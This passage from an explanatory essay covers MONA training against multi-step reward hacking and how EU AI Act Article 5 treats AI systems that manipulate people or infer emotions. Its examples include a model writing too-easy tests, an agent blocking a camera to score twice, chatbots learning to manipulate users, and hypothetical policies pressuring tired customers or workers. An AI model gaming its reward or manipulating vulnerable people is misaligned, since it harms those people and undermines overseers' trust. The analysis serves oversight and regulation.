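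MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) is a later method that removes only incentives involving future steps. It trains a system on the reward for its current step plus an overseer's estimate, made without seeing the outcome, of how useful that step will be later. The system has no incentive to set up a reward for itself several steps ahead. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training, unlike MONA, taught the model to write tests that were too easy.

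*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined another of the original tests, in which an agent can cheat by blocking a camera and scoring twice. In the original published data, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time after ordinary training. After MONA training, it never cheated and did the task properly 99.9% of the time. These results relied on a perfect overseer. When Heath replaced it with a learned one, the best version still never cheated but did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. Heath's training runs were very short, which may explain much of the drop.

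MONA wouldn't help against the countdown, because the policy sends one message and gets its reward at once. It could help against a chatbot that spends weeks befriending lonely customers before selling them something. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues acknowledge that MONA can't prevent exploits that take a single step, such as sycophancy, and that a system trained with it still has an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval. Such a system also can't learn good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. They don't recommend MONA for present systems, whose risks they considered limited.

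An incentive to manipulate people is also a poor predictor of what a particular system does. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system may never learn to act on such an incentive, and that a system without one could manipulate someone by chance. Removing the incentive makes training less likely to produce exploitation, but the company still needs to test what the trained policy does to people.

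### Protections that need a human model

Some protections work without any model of people. The company could stop sending offers after ten at night, which requires only a clock. If 90 of every 100 tired recipients are tired at night, this rule would protect those 90. It wouldn't protect the other ten, such as a nurse who has just finished a night shift and gets her offer at noon. To protect her, a system has to estimate how tired she is.

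The same is true of a chatbot that should notice when someone is in distress. A user might mention that she hasn't slept for days and has stopped answering her friends, then ask for help moving all her savings into a new investment. No single phrase would trigger a simple filter, so a system has to combine the details to estimate her state of mind before it can suggest that she wait or talk to someone. A system trying to sell her the investment could use the same estimate. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for models that learn what each user wants, but concedes that such a model could also tailor its persuasion to a user's emotional vulnerabilities.

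Filtering data doesn't always make a model worse at protecting people. Rathi and Radford found that models with little medical knowledge could learn to refuse medical questions, and generalised from this training better than unfiltered models. But refusing a topic may require only recognising it. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which models trained without toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful behaviour. The researchers in those studies suspected that a model sometimes has to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. Recognising distress probably depends even more on understanding people.

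Suppose 200 of the company's 10,000 customers are in distress, and a separate component detects 80% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the others. If the company withholds offers from everyone flagged, it avoids sending them to 160 people in distress. It also withholds offers from 490 other people, and loses 98 sales if 20% of them would have accepted. A ban on internal human models would forbid this component, because its estimates affect what the system sends. Under the ban, the company would make those 98 sales but would also send offers to the 160 people in distress.

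A more precise restriction would allow the system to use its model of a customer to withhold an offer or suggest human help, but not to choose the timing or wording of a sale. Engineers could check this by raising the estimate of distress and seeing whether the system sells less. The company should also stop rewarding the selling policy for acceptances. Otherwise, training would continue to favour any message that persuades the 40 distressed customers the component misses.

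## Legal bans on manipulative effects and on inferring emotions

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, bans some manipulative systems because of their effects on people. Article 5(1)(f) bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, even if the systems influence nobody. Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and a company that breaks either one risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

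### The ban on manipulative techniques

Article 5(1)(a) applies only if four conditions hold together:

1. A company places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting someone's behaviour. They must appreciably impair her ability to make an informed decision, so that she makes one she wouldn't otherwise have made.
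4. This causes significant harm to her or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

The words "or the effect" matter for a policy that learns by black-box optimisation. Nobody at the subscription company set out to hurry tired people. If the ban required an objective, an investigator would have to find one in the company or in the policy. Because an effect is enough, she can measure what happens to customers instead. Paragraph 76 of the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) confirms that intent is not necessary. The ban can also apply before the effect has happened. In one of the Guidelines' examples, a company offers a chatbot to help people live healthily, but the chatbot pushes some of them to exercise without rest or water, which could cause a heart attack. The ban would apply if the company had taken no suitable precautions,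 even if it intended no harm.

The word "purposefully" in the second condition need not exclude a learned exploit, because the Commission reads it broadly, to include techniques that "objectively aim" to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice. Under paragraph 69, a system can meet the condition without any human intending it to manipulate people. It may have learned manipulative techniques because its training data contain many of them (here the Commission cites Carroll and colleagues), or because such techniques can "game" reinforcement learning from human feedback. Williams and colleagues' chatbots learned to manipulate simulated users in much this way. Under paragraph 73, a system may likewise learn to deceive because deception improves its performance. None of this requires a human model, so the condition would not distinguish the fixed-trick policy from the general-model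 policy.

The fourth condition would probably exclude both, since an unwanted subscription usually costs little. To judge whether harm is significant, the Commission considers how severe and lasting it is, how vulnerable the victims are and how many people it affects. But the effects on individuals must always be material, so a million people losing €5 each would presumably not be enough. If the policy sold loans that people couldn't repay, the harm could easily be significant. EU consumer law has no such threshold and might apply to the subscription offers as well.

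An authority would normally consider how a technique affects an average member of the group it targets. This test could miss a chatbot that manipulates only 2% of its users. The Commission therefore lets authorities consider particular individuals instead, for example when a system tailors its manipulation to each person.

### When manipulation is incidental

Paragraph 69 also makes an exception for manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental". The Commission would not treat the system's techniques as purposefully manipulative in that case, as long as the provider has taken appropriate precautions where significant harm is reasonably likely. The Commission doesn't define "incidental". Its closest example is a chatbot that sometimes makes up false information. Such output may not count as deception if, for instance, the provider has warned users, added safeguards and kept the chatbot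 out of sensitive areas such as health.

Suppose two companies send people the same loan offers at midnight, with the same countdown. At the first, an AI policy chose the hour and the countdown because they brought in the most acceptances. At the second, an AI system chooses only who gets an offer. An employee schedules the messages for midnight because computing is cheaper then, and the countdown comes from an old template. Tired customers feel the same pressure from both companies, but training selected that pressure only at the first.

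An investigator could look for such selection by comparing the policy before and after it trained on people's responses. If the countdown went from appearing in 3% of messages to 95%, training must have favoured it. This wouldn't show that the countdown works by manipulation, because training can also spread useless habits, like the misplaced goodbyes of Meta's chatbot. To test whether it does, the company could add a line to a random half of the messages saying that the same offer will be open next week. If 80% of people accept without the line and 50% accept with it, hurrying people accounts for 30 percentage points of the acceptance rate.

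These tests don't involve looking for a model of people, and the fixed-trick policy could fail them as badly as the general-model policy. Finding such a model would still be useful evidence, because it is hard to call the pressure on a customer incidental if the policy estimates how tired she is and waits until she is exhausted. But failing to find one wouldn't make the pressure incidental.

One of the Commission's advertising examples could easily lead people to make that mistake. It describes as manipulation a system that secretly infers consumers' emotions and offers them products at higher prices when they are most likely to buy. The general-model policy closely resembles this system. The fixed-trick policy reaches the same people at the same moment without inferring anything, so an authority that reasoned from the example might exempt it, even though the wording of Article 5(1)(a) gives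 no reason to do so.

What a policy may have learned about people matters more when an authority judges the provider's precautions. The Commission asks whether the provider could reasonably have foreseen the harm and taken suitable measures against it. Blocking countdowns might not be enough if the policy has a general model of people, and a company that had estimated a 0.3 probability of such a model could hardly call a new exploit unforeseeable. The authority would have to ask what the company knew about likely transfer and how it had tested for it, which it could do without deciding whether the policy itself knew anything.

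Under paragraph 82 of the guidelines, the objective of distorting behaviour may belong to the provider, to the company using the system, or to the system itself as one of its "implicit objectives". An authority that relied on the system's own objective would have to say what the policy is aiming at, but it can avoid this by relying on the effect of distorting behaviour instead.

### Exploiting age, disability or poverty

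Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban again applies only if the system has the objective or effect of distorting their behaviour and the significant harm condition is met. It doesn't require a manipulative technique. The Commission excludes loneliness because anyone may experience it, and tiredness would presumably be excluded for the same reason. Article 5(1)(a) could still cover a system that exploited either.

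Being deeply in debt can count as a specific economic situation. One example of exploitation is an algorithm that targets people in low-income postcodes with advertisements for predatory financial products. A system that affects poor people disproportionately only because its training data were biased doesn't automatically exploit them. But the Commission would treat it as exploitation if the provider knew of unlawful discrimination and the significant harm likely to follow, and took no suitable steps to correct it. Such a case depends on the provider's knowledge, which its engineers could have even if the system is a table of postcodes.

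### The ban on inferring emotions

Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies even if no one is influenced or harmed. The reasons in the Act's preamble include the systems' intrusiveness, the power that employers and schools have over people, and doubts about whether the systems work.

A call centre therefore may not use voice recognition to track whether its employees are angry. This ban doesn't stop it from using the same software on its customers, perhaps to help employees cope with angry ones. The Commission also allows employers to use emotion recognition for an employee's personal training, as long as the results don't reach human resources staff or affect the employee's job.

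The text of the ban does not specify how the system gets its information, but the Commission limits the ban to inferences from biometric data, to match the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system. Biometric data come from technical processing of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics, such as her voice, face or way of typing. The ban therefore covers software that infers an employee's anger from how she types an email, but not software that infers it from the email's words, even if the words reveal more.

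The ban uses "emotion" in a wide sense that includes intentions, and an employer can't avoid it by calling anger an "angry attitude". But pain and fatigue count as physical states, not emotions, so a system is allowed to detect that a driver is getting tired and tell him to rest. The ban also wouldn't cover a workplace version of the general-model policy that estimated tiredness from employees' voices and used the estimates to pressure them.

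The exceptions for safety and medical uses are narrow. "Safety" means protecting life and health, not preventing theft, and the medical exception doesn't cover general stress monitoring or burnout detection. An employer may measure stress where it creates a specific danger, such as when people work with dangerous machines. But in an ordinary office, a system that detected distress in an employee's voice and suggested a break could be illegal. The ban rules out some protections along with the abuses, as a ban on internal human models would.

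The Commission distinguishes between identifying an emotion and inferring one, and the ban covers both. A system identifies an emotion by comparing, for example, a facial expression with one programmed into it. It infers an emotion by deducing it through its own analysis, including with methods that learn from data how to detect emotions. Detecting a smile or a raised voice doesn't count as either unless the system concludes from it that the person is happy or angry. The Commission's examples all involve systems that either reach such a conclusion or don't try to.

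### A system that responds to workers' voices

A policy trained by black-box optimisation may not fit either description. Suppose a call centre uses one to choose the message that appears on a worker's screen after each call. The system measures the pitch, loudness and speed of her voice, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results. She sees "Take the next call when you are ready" if the total is low and "Your colleagues are covering for you" if it is high. The system gets a reward of 1 if she takes another call within a minute and 0 if she takes a break. In training, the second message worked best on people with high, loud, fast voices. The system has no variable for emotion, and its builders were not thinking about emotions.

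Suppose that workers are upset after 20% of calls, and that the system shows the second message after 80% of those calls and 10% of the others. The probability that a worker who gets this message is upset is

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.16 / 0.24 ≈ 0.67.

A supervisor who saw the message on her screen would have learned a lot about how she felt. The system uses biometric data at work and has no medical or safety purpose, so whether Article 5(1)(f) applies depends on what "infer" means. Chalmers accepted that people sometimes have to settle what a word in a law means, and this is one of those cases.

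If inferring requires a stated conclusion, such as "upset: 0.8", the ban doesn't apply. But then an employer could make an illegal emotion detector legal by removing the display and connecting the rest directly to the messages. The Commission would probably disapprove, since it objects to renaming emotions as attitudes. That case is somewhat different, though, because here the employer would have removed the conclusion rather than renamed it.

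The ban would be too broad if it covered every system whose output carries information about emotions. A headset that lowers its volume when someone shouts gives a clue that she may be angry, but the Commission doesn't count detecting a raised voice as emotion recognition.

On a third reading, which is close to the representational criterion, the system infers that a worker is upset if something inside it tracks her being upset, not just how her voice sounds, and this affects the message. An investigator could test the system on calm people talking loudly and fast in a noisy room. If they get the second message as often as upset people do, the system is responding to sound. If they rarely get it, while upset people who have gone quiet often do, the system has learned to track something closer to emotion. A sum of three measurements would almost certainly treat the loud, calm workers as upset,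 but a large neural network trained on recordings might not.

Even that might not settle whether the ban covers the network. The definition the Commission relies on refers to systems "for the purpose of" identifying or inferring emotions, and the employer could say its purpose was to shorten breaks. An authority could answer that the system shortens breaks by inferring emotions. Because the Commission wants all the bans in Article 5 read narrowly, this one probably doesn't cover the simple system, but it is unclear whether it covers the network.

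Article 5(1)(a) raises none of these difficulties. The message makes people feel guilty, training selected it because it works, and workers give up breaks they would otherwise have taken. The main question is how much harm this does. One missed break wouldn't count as significant harm, but a year of them might if people became ill, since the Commission takes cumulative effects into account. The investigator would need to compare the health of workers who had received the messages with the health of those who hadn't. This wouldn't require looking inside the system.

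| System at the call centre | Does Article 5(1)(a) apply? | Does Article 5(1)(f) apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Adds up voice measurements and presses workers to skip breaks | Yes, if significant harm is likely | Probably not |
| Estimates from voices how upset workers are and presses them to skip breaks | Yes, if significant harm is likely | Yes |
| Estimates from voices how upset workers are and only tells their manager | Probably not | Yes |
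| Estimates from voices how tired workers are and presses them to skip breaks | Yes, if significant harm is likely | No |

An employer could comply with Article 5(1)(f) by replacing the second system in the table with the first. The workers might then get almost the same messages after the same calls. They would still benefit from the ban, because their employer would no longer have a record of their feelings, but it wouldn't protect them from the pressure.

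### The 2026 amendment and enforcement

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left Articles 5(1)(a), (b) and (f) unchanged. It added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026, as Jarovsky reported in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

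The new bans deal more directly with results that nobody intended. A provider breaks them if the system's intended purpose is to generate such material. It also breaks them if generating it is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of, for example, the system's design or training, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Under a similar rule for manipulation, authorities would not have to separate purposeful techniques from incidental ones. They could run the system repeatedly to see whether the exploit recurred, as the countdowns would every time with both subscription policies, and then examine what the provider had done to prevent it.

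The European Parliament and Council also postponed the requirements for many high-risk systems until 2 December 2027. These systems include emotion recognition outside work and education, so a shop that infers its customers' moods from their voices won't have to meet the requirements before then.

The European Commission's guidelines aren't binding. *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (European Commission, 2025) notes that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation, and lists no later version of the guidelines.

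National authorities enforce most of the Act, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them. Under the 2026 amendment, the Commission's AI Office generally has sole responsibility for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The AI Office would therefore usually handle a large developer's chatbot, while a national authority would handle the call centre's system. In October 2026, Euronews ran the headline *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). An employer with a system like the call centre's therefore probably has little enforcement practice to show what authorities will count as "incidental" or as inferring an emotion.
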